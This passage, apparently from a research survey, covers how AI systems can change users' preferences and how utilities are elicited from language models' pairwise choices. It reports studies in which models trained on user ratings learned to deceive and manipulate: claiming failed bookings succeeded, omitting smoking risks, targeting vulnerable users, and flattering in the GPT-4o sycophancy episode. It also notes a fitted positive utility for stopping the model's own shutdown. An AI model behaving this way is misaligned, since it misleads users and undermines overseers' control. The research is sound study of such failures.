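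Final reward resembles the usual form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge an answer after reading it. They may know more by then, but the system is rewarded for anything that makes their judgment more favorable, including flattering them and hiding information.

Initial reward can lock in harmful beliefs, although it looks safer because the system gets no credit for satisfying a new preference. If Bob already believes the conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences, it will keep him believing them and push him back if he changes his mind. A person's initial preferences can also call for a change that the person will regret. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet although he would hate being one. An assistant that maximizes initial reward makes him a poet and keeps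 him one, however unhappy he becomes. Natural shifts reward and myopic reward lead to the same outcome.

ParetoUD is the paper's own proposal. It calls a policy $\pi$ unambiguously desirable if every reward function rates it at least as high as the policy of doing nothing, $\pi_{\text{noop}}$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{noop}}}\Big[\sum_t R_\theta(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})\Big]\quad\text{for every }\theta\in\Theta$$

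From these policies, the designer picks one that no other policy in the set can beat under one reward function without scoring lower under another. This allows a tutor or a therapist to change someone if the person's earlier and later selves would both approve, but in Bob's case only inaction qualifies.

An ordinary Markov decision process can express whichever of these notions a designer chooses, provided that its states record the whole history. Including the person's taste in the state lets a single reward function cover every case, but the designer must still decide which taste to use when scoring each step.

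### How steady people's moral choices are

People's answers also change when no system is trying to influence them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), Keswani, Cousins and colleagues had people choose repeatedly which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Eight features described each patient, including the years of life to be gained, the number of dependent children, drinking habits and past violent crimes. Participants took part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each. Six of the comparisons came up twice in every session, with the patients and features in random order to make the comparisons harder to remember. The analysis covers the 404 people who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. An earlier study with the same kind of choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), ran for ten sessions but had fewer than 50 participants.

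On average, 6% to 20% of a person's answers to a repeated comparison differed from that person's most common answer, depending on the comparison. Someone who tossed a coin each time would average 34% to 38% rather than 50%, because six to ten tosses seldom split evenly. The 6% to 20% figure combines repeats within a session with repeats days apart, so it does not measure only change between sessions.

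Answers were less stable when the comparison involved more trade-offs, when the person used more features, when they took longer to decide, and when their other choices implied that they valued the two options almost equally. Keswani and colleagues conclude that the instability is more than random noise. The last result only weakly supports this, since a Bradley–Terry chooser with fixed utilities would also switch most often between options of nearly equal utility.

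The models that the researchers fitted to each person's choices in each session provide better evidence of drift. The researchers used the models from different sessions to predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and measured how far the predictions agreed beyond chance. Some disagreement was inevitable because sixty choices determine such a model only roughly, but disagreement also grew slightly with the time between sessions (the rank correlation between agreement and elapsed time was −0.12).

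Keswani and colleagues then divided people by the stability of their answers and of their fitted models, and they propose three mechanisms:

- **Simplifying.** The 196 people with steadier answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them.
- **Varying answers with little change of preference.** Another 55 people weighed many features in every session. Their answers varied, but their fitted models stayed similar.
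- **Reweighting.** For the remaining 153 people, whose answers and models were both unstable, the importance of the features shifted considerably between sessions.

The paper reports that the shift in the last group increased strongly over the sessions, but it measures shift as a running total, which cannot fall. Comparing this group with the others is therefore more informative.

These differences affect any system that learns from such choices. A Bradley–Terry model trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the reweighting group than for people who were stable in both respects. In three of four tests, the model's errors for the reweighting group also became more frequent as time passed after training.

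The cause of a change matters as much as its size. People may simplify how they choose because they are tired or because they have worked out what matters to them. A system should probably ignore the first kind of change, but it should follow the second. Choices alone don't distinguish the two, so Keswani and colleagues recommend also asking people for their reasons. Those reasons may not match the choices, though. In the extended version of *Moral Change or Noise?*, the people with the steadiest answers named more features as important than their choices reflected. Sessions were only about 45 hours apart on average, and the participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, so the results may not carry over to doctors or to changes over years.

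### Models that learn to influence the users who rate them

The most direct experiments on influence use simulated people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Marcus Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models. In each round, they collected conversations, then trained the model towards the well-rated ones and away from the badly rated ones.

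In one setting, users asked whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the risks, and far more users went ahead. In another setting, the model had to book travel with a tool that failed, and it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip. In simulated therapy and political discussion, it learned to endorse what users already wanted or believed, even violence or drug use.

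These behaviors influence people in different ways. Talking someone into smoking or out of a trip changes what they want to do, while a false booking confirmation changes what they believe. Endorsement can earn a good rating without changing the user's preferences.

The researchers also ran the therapy setting with only 2% of users rewarding harmful advice. The model learned to recognize these users from hints about their character and treated nearly everyone else appropriately. Training did not change its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so tests of average behavior would have missed the problem. Mixing in safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behavior in therapy. Removing harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking task, however, the model then stopped lying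 and instead discouraged people from traveling, which is harder to detect.

Williams and colleagues found similar behavior in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, and the researchers acknowledge that the feedback in the smoking setting was unrealistic. Simulated users may also make manipulation look more common than it is. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) found more manipulative cues, such as appeals to fear or guilt, in synthetic dialogues than in conversations with real participants. A judge model found such cues in 30.3% of responses to real participants discussing public policy when the experimenters explicitly steered the tested model to manipulate, and in 8.8% when they didn't.

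El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, report misalignment in models that compete for audiences, which were again simulated. At Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict which chatbot responses would receive a heart emoji from real users, who give one to about one message in a thousand. They then trained a chatbot on this prediction together with scores for helpfulness and safety, and compared versions on live traffic. A weight of 0.1 on the prediction raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%, and a weight of 0.3 raised it by 28% but reduced the helpfulness score more. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly", and training too hard for hearts produced repetitive farewells such as "Bye! Sending Love!"

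OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. It began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes several changes that may have contributed, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users in a trial liked it. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

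*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real conversations for the potential to disempower users, for example by distorting their beliefs or value judgments. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of positive ratings than the average conversation. This doesn't show that people liked the disempowering part, because the ratings apply to whole conversations and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. But it does suggest that training on such ratings could reinforce disempowering behavior.

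There is strong evidence from real users that ratings can favor pleasing responses, but much weaker evidence that training on ratings changes what users want. To show that it does, an experimenter would have to measure people's preferences before and after weeks of use, compare them with the preferences of people assigned to a model not trained on ratings, and account for raters whose standards rise as models improve.

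### Telling welcome change from unwelcome change

Such an experiment could show that a system had changed people's preferences, but not whether the change was welcome. Carroll and colleagues compare Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. Diana dislikes being nudged when she is tired, but once she is energized she wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. The rewards and transitions are identical to Bob's. Many people would approve of the nudge and object to the conspiracy theories, but a rule would need more information than the rewards and transitions to treat the two cases differently.

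A designer could score each outcome as the person would if their beliefs were correct, so that a system gains nothing by lying about a booking. This would probably also distinguish Bob from Diana, but it would help little with the music listener, whose new taste need not involve any false belief.

Another option is to ask people which changes they would welcome. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting reward functions score changes of reward function directly, which their framework doesn't do. The listener could then ask for unfamiliar music, or ask the service not to cultivate new tastes. People's earlier and later selves may also disagree about which changes are welcome, as Diana's do about nudging. Some philosophers would appeal instead to an idealized self who is fully informed and calm, but no system can collect feedback from such a person.

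Approval after the fact is particularly unreliable when the system has had a long time to shape it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which prolonged interaction makes a system's objectives part of what its users want. A user might then sincerely ask for whatever benefits the company that runs the system.

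None of these proposals separates welcome from unwelcome change in every case. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) accepts that alignment is underdetermined until someone decides which of a person's changing preferences count, and it aims to govern influence responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality. An evaluator can still report separate scores for a person's original and later preferences. An evaluator who reports that the music service raised satisfaction from 30 to 36 should also report that it fell from 30 to 0 by the listener's original taste.

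## Eliciting choices and fitting a utility scale

Researchers can also measure patterns in a language model's own choices. They pick a set of outcomes, ask the model to choose between pairs of them presented in both orders, repeat each question, and fit a utility to every outcome. They then check whether the utilities predict choices left out of the fit. Mazeika and colleagues applied this whole procedure to 23 models.

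### Asking the questions

The study used 500 short descriptions of states of the world, ranging from "You receive a kayak" to an asteroid impact that devastates the Earth. For each question, the model saw two of them and had to choose which it would prefer, answering only "A" or "B".

This wording doesn't make clear that choosing one outcome prevents the other, so a model could take the question to be about which piece of news is more welcome. It also doesn't describe the rest of the world. As Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge, a model that believes a cure for cancer already exists may put little value on news of one. Two models with the same values could therefore give different answers because they hold different beliefs about the world.

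With 500 outcomes, there are 124,750 possible pairs. The researchers asked each model about 8,965 of them, ten times in each order, for a total of 179,300 answers per model. They began with a random set in which every outcome appeared in two pairs. After each round of fitting, they added up to 500 more pairs, favoring outcomes with similar fitted utilities and few comparisons so far. They favored similar utilities because a choice between very unequal outcomes, such as a kayak and an asteroid impact, would reveal very little. For the same number of questions, this method gave more accurate utilities than picking pairs at random.

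*Mind the Gap* (2026) compared only 16 values, such as privacy and security, so it could ask about all 240 ordered pairs in five different wordings. It set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero. At that setting, a model nearly always gives its most probable answer, so repeating a question doesn't show whether the model's preference is slight or strong. Mazeika and colleagues used a temperature of 1, at which the frequency of each answer shows the strength of the preference. Temperature made little difference to their average utilities for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini (the correlations were above 0.99). One likely reason is that each outcome appears in about 36 pairs, and its wins and losses help to place it on the scale even when single comparisons are crude.

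### Fitting the scale and checking it

Mazeika and colleagues fitted a Thurstonian model, which for 500 outcomes meant estimating 1,000 numbers, an average utility and a variance for each.

The check uses randomly selected pairs that were not used for fitting. Random selection matters because the fitting pairs include an unusually large number of close choices. A prediction is correct if the model more often chose the outcome with the higher utility. For GPT-4o, 92.0% of predictions were correct. Utilities fitted to a simulated chooser that answered at random predicted only 50.3% of its choices.

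They also report each model's average confidence, meaning the share of answers that went to the more popular option in each pair. GPT-4o averaged 90.3% and the random chooser 58.7%. The random chooser scores above 50% because 20 coin tosses seldom split evenly, so a model with a confidence of 60% would have shown almost no preferences.

Held-out accuracy rose with the models' scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge (correlation 0.76). More capable models were also more decisive and less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The researchers also tried to predict utilities from the models' internal activity with a simple linear formula. Its predictions were little better than chance for Llama-3.2-1B, but nearly as accurate as the fitted scale for the much larger Llama-3.3-70B.

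Part of this trend may reflect decisiveness rather than better-ordered preferences. When a model is nearly indifferent between two outcomes, luck largely determines which one it picks more often in 20 answers, and no scale could predict the result. A model with fewer near-ties will therefore score higher even if its preferences are no more orderly. The random chooser doesn't rule this out, since it has no preferences to order. The trend comes from models released by early 2025, so it needs checking on newer models.

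### A scale without a zero

The choices a utility scale predicts depend only on the differences between utilities, so adding the same number to every utility changes their ratios but not the predicted choices. One of the paper's illustrations gives a ceramic coffee mug a utility of −0.64, $5,000 a utility of −0.49, stopping an attempt to shut the model down 0.31, and the discovery of a new fundamental particle 0.92. The utility of the discovery is about three times that of stopping the shutdown. Adding 1 to every utility changes these two values to 1.92 and 1.31, and the ratio falls to about one and a half.

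For the same reason, the negative utility for $5,000 means only that it ranks below the fit's arbitrary zero point, not that the model would rather not have the money.

Ratios of differences are safer. The gap between avoiding shutdown and the discovery is 0.61, and the gap between the mug and the money is 0.15. The first gap is about four times the second, and shifting or stretching the whole scale doesn't change that. This doesn't establish that the first gap represents four times as much value. The first version of the paper allows utilities to be shifted or rescaled, while the later conference version allows any change that keeps the outcomes in order. A ranking alone supports only the second description. To interpret the size of the gaps, a researcher also needs either a model of the noise or data on choices between gambles.

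Mazeika and colleagues fitted utilities to gambles, such as a 50% chance of $100, and compared each with the average utility of the gamble's possible outcomes. The two were closer in more capable models. This gives some support for treating the gaps between outcomes' utilities in those models as quantities, but it doesn't establish a zero point. A researcher who needs one could add an outcome such as "nothing changes" and measure from there, though the results would depend on how the model interprets that phrase.

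### Computing exchange rates

Exchange rates don't need a zero, because they compare amounts that have equal utility. For each good $X$, such as lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues measured the utility of several quantities $N$ and fitted the curve

$$U_X(N)=a_X\ln N+b_X$$

Every doubling of the quantity adds the same amount of utility, and the slope $a_X$ determines how much. Setting $U_X(N)$ equal to $U_Y(M)$ gives the number of units of $X$ that match $M$ units of $Y$:

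$$N=\exp\!\left(\frac{a_Y\ln M+b_Y-b_X}{a_X}\right)$$

Shifting the scale adds the same number to $b_X$ and $b_Y$, which cancels. Stretching it multiplies everything in the fraction, and this cancels too.

The exponential can turn a mild preference into a large exchange rate. Suppose that a model, offered equal quantities of two goods, chooses $Y$ two times out of three. Under Bradley–Terry, this is a utility gap of 0.69. If both slopes are 1, two units of $X$ match one unit of $Y$. If both slopes are 0.3, because the model is less sensitive to quantity, it takes about ten units of $X$. A tenfold exchange rate may therefore reflect low sensitivity to quantity as much as a strong preference for $Y$.

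When the slopes differ, the rate also depends on the quantity. With $a_X=0.8$, $a_Y=1$ and a gap of 2 between the intercepts, one unit of $Y$ matches about 12 units of $X$, but 100 units of $Y$ match about 3,850, or about 39 per unit. The researchers combine comparisons in both directions into a single rate, which hides this dependence.

The researchers found that GPT-4o valued lives in Pakistan most, then lives in China, then lives in the United States. It traded roughly ten Christian lives for one atheist life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The researchers note that the model's answers may contradict such rankings when someone asks about them directly. They left out any good whose curve fitted poorly, but a close fit doesn't guarantee a plausible exchange rate. In the first version of the paper, a graph of exchange rates between individuals includes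 a value of 6.4 × 10²¹. A close fit also doesn't guarantee that the rate will be the same in another setting.

### When the order changes the answer

Many models favor an option because of where it appears. The simplest way to represent this is to add a fixed amount $\delta$ to the log-odds of choosing whichever option comes first. The log-odds of choosing A are then $u_A-u_B+\delta$ when A comes first and $u_A-u_B-\delta$ when it comes second.

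Suppose a model chooses A 95% of the time when A comes first and 55% of the time when it comes second. The log-odds are $\ln(0.95/0.05)=2.94$ and $\ln(0.55/0.45)=0.20$. Half their sum, 1.57, is the preference for A, and half their difference, 1.37, is the position effect. Averaging the two rates to get 75% hides a position effect almost as large as the preference. It also understates the preference, since log-odds of 1.57 correspond to choosing A 83% of the time.

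| Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Average | Preference for A | Position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 55% | 75% | 1.57 | 1.37 |
| 75% | 75% | 75% | 1.10 | 0 |
| 99% | 3% | 51% | 0.56 | 4.04 |

A fit to the averages would treat the first two rows alike. The third row would look like indifference, although without the position effect the model would choose A 64% of the time.

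Ten answers in each order are too few to measure both quantities well for a single pair. If the position effect is similar across pairs, a researcher can estimate it from all the pairs together by adding $\delta$ to the fitted model. Swapping the options also changes their labels, so a model that seems to favor the first position may instead favor the letter A. The researcher has to vary the labels separately to tell which. When Mazeika and colleagues replaced A and B with labels such as "Red" and "Blue" or "1" and "2", the utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini remained highly correlated. With a long list of outcomes, the utilities of a few could still have changed a lot without lowering the correlation much.

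Order effects remain common in openly available models. *STONIC* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 35 model configurations and found a significant position effect in all 18 that gave enough usable answers. Ten favored the first position and eight the second. The largest effect moved the share of first-position choices 16 percentage points from an even split.

### Indifference or distorted preferences

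A model's choice between two options can change when their order is swapped. Mazeika and colleagues argue that a model with no preference between the options still has to answer, and may do so by always picking the same letter. Offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" in both orders, but it always took the money when they raised the amount to $10,000 and always took the car when they lowered it to $1,000. Averaging the two orders turns a constant "A" into a 50–50 split, and for many models this clearly improved the utilities' accuracy on held-out pairs.

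The car example shows that a position effect can coexist with clear preferences between options that differ more. It is weaker evidence that the model uses position to express indifference. A small fixed bonus for the first option would produce the same answers, because it would change the choice only when the options were close in value. Averaging would also improve the fit if the model had such a bonus.

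In *Fragile Preferences*, Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025) tried to separate the two explanations. They had GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B choose between résumés and between paint colors for a child's room, with the options sorted into four levels of quality. For the color choices at temperature zero, the model picked the same position at least 98% of the time in each of the 12 combinations of model and quality level.

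That result is compatible with indifference, but also with what Yin and colleagues call a fragile preference, a real preference that the order of the options can override. In their numerical example, option $a$ has a utility of 5, option $b$ has 5.1, and coming first adds 0.2. Without noise, the first option always wins. With a random amount between −0.4 and 0.4 added to the first option's utility, $a$ wins 62.5% of the time when it comes first, and $b$ wins 87.5% of the time when it does. Over both orders, $b$ wins 62.5% of the time, which reveals the preference for $b$.

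The researchers therefore repeated the color choices at temperature 1. Eight of the 12 combinations showed a statistically significant preference for one color, so at least in those cases position had been overriding a preference. The other four could reflect indifference or preferences too slight to detect. In one résumé comparison, a model chose one candidate 1.5 times as often as the other across both orders, although at temperature 0 the order would have determined its choice.

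The direction of the position effect also varied with the quality of the options. All three models tended to favor the first option when both were good and the second when both were poor, though they switched at different levels of quality. A single $\delta$ for each model would not capture this reversal, so a careful fit would include separate position effects for good and poor outcomes.

Yin and colleagues conclude that averaging cannot reliably correct such distortions, but this conflicts less with Mazeika and colleagues than it seems to. Averaging at temperature zero erases a fragile preference because it leaves an even split. As a remedy, Yin and colleagues propose asking many times in both orders at a higher temperature, which is much the same as what Mazeika and colleagues had done.

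A constant answer can also come from a failure to understand the question. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave 30 models 960 prompts about investments, with a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years. When the prompt set no deadline, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 kept the same preference when the order of the options changed. With a deadline of one to five years, only the six-month investment could pay out in time, yet the model chose the ten-year one 47–53% of the time. Its choices followed the position of the options, and the label format and the size of the reward made almost no difference. Averaging would record this as indifference, although the question had a correct answer.

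Of the 30 models, only commercial ones such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models chose the investment that met the deadline 95–100% of the time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues report that the smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons. A researcher can include a few questions like these, with known correct answers, to check whether a model's even splits are likely to mean indifference.

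Counterbalancing the order of the options is often enough to recover a ranking. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), three models chose between offers that differed in features such as the view and the cancellation terms. The fitted feature weights were similar when the options were reversed, even though the order bias persisted. For some smaller models, the bias was too strong to fit a choice model.

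The independent noise in a random utility model does not fully account for a position effect, which pushes every answer in the same direction. Asking in both orders and averaging the answers cancels that push, but it also shrinks the measured preference, as in the example where 83% became 75%. If the shrinkage differs from pair to pair, it distorts the gaps between utilities and any exchange rates computed from them, though the ranking may stay the same. Someone who uses the AI to compare two job applicants will usually ask only once, in one order, so for them the position effect is part of the AI's behavior, even if the averages predict other averages well.

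### Ratings, choices and free writing

Forced choice is one of several ways to elicit preferences. Chetvergov and colleagues presented each model with 5,144 situations in several formats. The models rated possible responses one at a time, chose between two responses shown in both orders, and wrote their own answers. They also completed a standard 40-item questionnaire about values. The researchers derived a ranking of ten basic values, including security, achievement and benevolence, from each format and compared the rankings within each model.

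| Formats compared | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | 0.73 |
| Choices and free writing | 0.50 |
| Ratings and free writing | 0.43 |
| Questionnaire and free writing | 0.04 |

The last row covers 14 configurations and the others 17. Questionnaire answers thus barely predicted which values a model would express in its own writing. Ratings predicted choices better. In the typical configuration, the model chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, with ties counting as half.

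In one case, the model GLM-4.7 rated a response about support and financial advice highest, but a different response won all eight of its pairwise comparisons. The model's own answer focused on legal options, safety and regaining control.

Some of the disagreement arises because values are hard to identify in free text. One automatic scorer found no values in almost half of the written answers, while four others found some in at least 96%. Three human annotators agreed only moderately. Such errors lower the correlations with free writing, so the true agreement is probably somewhat higher than the table shows. *GYROval* (2026) also notes as a limitation that the study excluded proprietary frontier models because it examined the models' internal states as well.

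When Chetvergov and colleagues later had the models choose between their own written answer and one of the prepared responses, all 17 configurations with enough data favored their own. The typical score was 0.79, where 1 means the model always chose its own answer in both orders. Many favored their own answer even when it expressed different values from their earlier choices. A researcher who has a model compare its own writing with other text may therefore measure a preference for its own writing rather than for the values expressed in it.

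## Testing whether one utility scale fits the choices

A Bradley–Terry or Thurstonian fit assigns a utility to every option, even when the choices are inconsistent. A scale can predict most held-out choices, as GPT-4o's did, without showing why it mispredicts the rest. The model may apply one ordering noisily, in which case more trials will bring its average choices closer to the scale. If it instead switches between several orderings, more trials will only make the misfit clearer.

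### Firm preferences that look like indifference

Suppose an agent answers each question by following one of three preference orderings without error, and uses each ordering a third of the time.

| Ordering in use | A or B? | B or C? | C or A? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | A | B | A |
| B, C, A | B | B | C |
| C, A, B | A | C | C |
| Overall | A wins 2/3 | B wins 2/3 | C wins 2/3 |

The majority choices form a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each option wins two thirds of its comparisons with one rival and one third with the other, so it wins half overall. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model means finding utilities that make each option's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Equal utilities do that here, so the fitted model implies indifference, as it would for an agent that chose by tossing a coin.

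*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains the general rule behind this result. With complete data and a separate utility for each option, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks options by their Borda scores, which are their average shares of wins against the alternatives.

The ranking can therefore depend on which alternatives the researcher includes. Suppose the researcher adds a paraphrase of B, and the agent is indifferent between the two versions. A now beats two of the three other alternatives two thirds of the time, so its score rises to 56%. Both versions of B score 50%, and C falls to 44%. The fit now ranks A first and C last, although none of the agent's three orderings has changed. Halpern and colleagues discuss this sensitivity as a problem for reward models, because language models generate many near-copies of the same answer.

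### Strong stochastic transitivity

Let $p_{ij}$ be the probability of choosing option $i$ over option $j$. Choices satisfy strong stochastic transitivity if, whenever $p_{ij}$ and $p_{jk}$ are both at least one half,

$$p_{ik}\ge\max(p_{ij},\,p_{jk})$$

On a single utility scale, if A beats B 70% of the time and B beats C 80% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. The utility gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, so it should be at least as easy to detect as either. The Bradley–Terry model predicts 90%. In the example with three orderings, A should beat C at least two thirds of the time but does so only one third.

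Chawla and colleagues measure the average size of such shortfalls. They sort the options by Borda score and compute

$$D=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{(i,j,k)\in T}\max\big(\max(p_{ij},p_{jk})-p_{ik},\;0\big)$$

where $T$ is the set of all triples in which $i$ scores at least as high as $j$, and $j$ at least as high as $k$. This deficit is rarely zero even for a chooser with one ordering, because observed frequencies vary by chance. The researchers therefore estimate how large it would be under a single ordering. They fit a curve that converts differences in Borda score into choice probabilities, requiring only that the curve never fall as the difference grows. From this curve they simulate 1,000 data sets with the same number of comparisons as the real one. A real deficit larger than nearly all the simulated ones is evidence against noise around one ordering.

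The condition holds only if the noise is equally large for every option, which the Thurstonian model doesn't require. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with a variance of 8.75 for A and 0.25 for B and C. A then beats B 63% of the time, B beats C 92% of the time, and A beats C only 75% of the time. These choices violate strong stochastic transitivity even though the agent has a single ordering, because its judgments of A are noisier. A large deficit is therefore evidence against Bradley–Terry, but not necessarily against the Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues used. A cycle among majority choices is evidence against both, because in either model the option with the higher average utility wins more than half the time.

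An agent can pass this test without having a single ordering. If it uses the ordering A, B, C half the time and the reverse the other half, it will choose each option in any pair 50% of the time. Those choices satisfy the condition, and separate pairwise questions can't distinguish the agent from one that chooses at random, however many are asked.

### Seven models and four tasks

Chawla and colleagues had their seven models judge which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit, which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. The car dilemmas came from the Moral Machine, a large experiment on what people think self-driving cars should do. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders, labelling the two options with random letters.

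In nearly all combinations of model and task, deficits were larger than a single ordering would produce. Some violations were cycles. For instance, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favored sacrificing the old woman over the athlete.

Pooling answers to different wordings or orders could have created these patterns, so the researchers repeated the test within each of the eight combinations of wording and order. The excess deficit remained statistically significant throughout, but its size varied widely. OLMo 3 7B had a median excess of 0.092 on the car dilemmas, or about nine percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, the excess was 0.0002, which is too small to matter in practice.

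### Estimating the number of orderings

To model several orderings, Chawla and colleagues fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry components:

$$P(A\succ B)=\sum_k \pi_k\left[\frac{\alpha_k}{2}+\frac{1-\alpha_k}{1+e^{-(u_{A,k}-u_{B,k})}}\right]$$

Here $\pi_k$ is the share of comparisons that come from component $k$, $u_{A,k}$ is the utility of A in that component, and $\alpha_k$ is the share of the component's answers that are coin tosses. The coin tosses allow for models that say they are picking at random. The fit allows up to five components. Their weights are summarized as an effective number of components, which is 2 for two equally common components and about 1.4 for a 90–10 split.

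| Model | Car dilemmas | Half-lives | Jokes | City populations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

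An asterisk marks a fit that did not converge well. In predicting pairs left out of the fit, the mixture improved on a single ordering most for the car dilemmas and half-lives, and little or not at all for jokes and city populations.

A component can reflect confusion about a fact rather than a set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for example, placed Denver 41st among the 50 cities in its dominant component but third in two others with a combined weight of 41%. Human answers to the car dilemmas, by contrast, contained one component that favored saving children and pregnant women (59%) and another that favored saving high-status people such as doctors and executives (26%). Gemma 4 31B's single ordering resembled the larger human component.

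The exact counts are uncertain. In simulations with a known answer, the method worked well for up to four components, but it was less accurate with five, especially when the components resembled one another, and it failed when coin tosses dominated. Five was also the maximum allowed, so the values of 4.89 and 4.86 are better read as "many" than as "five". Chawla and colleagues also note that the method cannot distinguish several orderings from noise that affects similar options together, and that nobody has yet validated the components independently.

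In eight of the 28 cases in the table, the effective number is 1.00, but the deficit test still rejected a single ordering with equal noise. One of them, OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, had an excess deficit of 0.077, among the largest in the study. The mixture doesn't explain these violations. The noise may be larger for some items than for others, or the model may compare different pairs by different criteria.

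### Orderings created by pooling

Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) found less support for mixtures in *Do large language models rank moral values?*. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2, pairs of short descriptions of someone violating a moral principle, such as fairness or loyalty, and asked which violation was worse. The descriptions covered seven principles at six levels of severity, and the pairs were shown in both orders, which gave 12 sets of choices per model and 60 in total. They read each model's probabilities for the two answers directly from its output, so they didn't need to repeat the questions.

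In 36 of the 60 sets, the options could be ranked in a single order so that the higher-ranked option had at least an even chance of winning every comparison. Only eight sets met a stricter standard of 90%, six of them from GPT-5.2. A mixture of orderings could reproduce the choice probabilities in only 13 sets.

It may seem odd that a mixture can fail where a single ordering passes, but the mixture has to reproduce the actual percentages. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. At most 10% of the orderings in the mixture put B above A, and at most 10% put C above B. The remaining 80% or more rank A above B and B above C, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. In general,

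$$p_{AC}\ge p_{AB}+p_{BC}-1$$

If A beats C only 60% of the time, the ordering A, B, C still describes the majority choices, but no mixture can produce the percentages. This limit also applies to mixtures of noisy Bradley–Terry components, such as those Chawla and colleagues fitted.

The two studies don't flatly contradict each other, because their tests differ. Wasson and colleagues count a set as a failure even if it misses the limit only slightly, whereas Chawla and colleagues test only whether a mixture predicts better than one ordering. The models and questions also differ, and Wasson and colleagues measured answers before the models did any reasoning.

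Their most useful finding for evaluators came from pooling each model's 12 sets by averaging them. Four of the five models then passed both the single-ordering test and the mixture test, and their rankings were nearly identical, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad or close to it. But the pooled rankings of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok matched none of the rankings from those models' individual sets, and Gemini's pooled answers fitted a mixture although none of its 12 sets did. Reversing the presentation order alone changed the ranking, or the violations of it, in 26 of 30 comparisons.

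Averaging a model's choices over both presentation orders cancels a position effect, but it can also produce a ranking that the model doesn't follow in either order. Chawla and colleagues controlled for wording and order in the deficit test, but their main mixture fits used pooled answers. Some of the fitted components could therefore reflect differences in how the questions were asked. Testing each wording and order separately before pooling would show whether they do.

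### Asking for prices in two ways

Some systems ask a language model to estimate what a person would pay, then use the resulting utilities to choose products. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such estimates fit a single scale. Because the estimates are in dollars, the test can check the sizes of the gaps between options as well as their order.

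Their hypothesis is that each item $x$ has a fixed dollar value $U(x)$, and that buying it at price $p$ is worth $U(x)-p$. The researchers ask for the value directly by asking for the most that the person would pay. They also ask the model to compare two offers, $x$ at price $p$ and $y$ at price $q$, and to say how much the price of $y$ would have to change to make the person indifferent. Under the hypothesis, the average answer should be

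$$[U(y)-q]-[U(x)-p]$$

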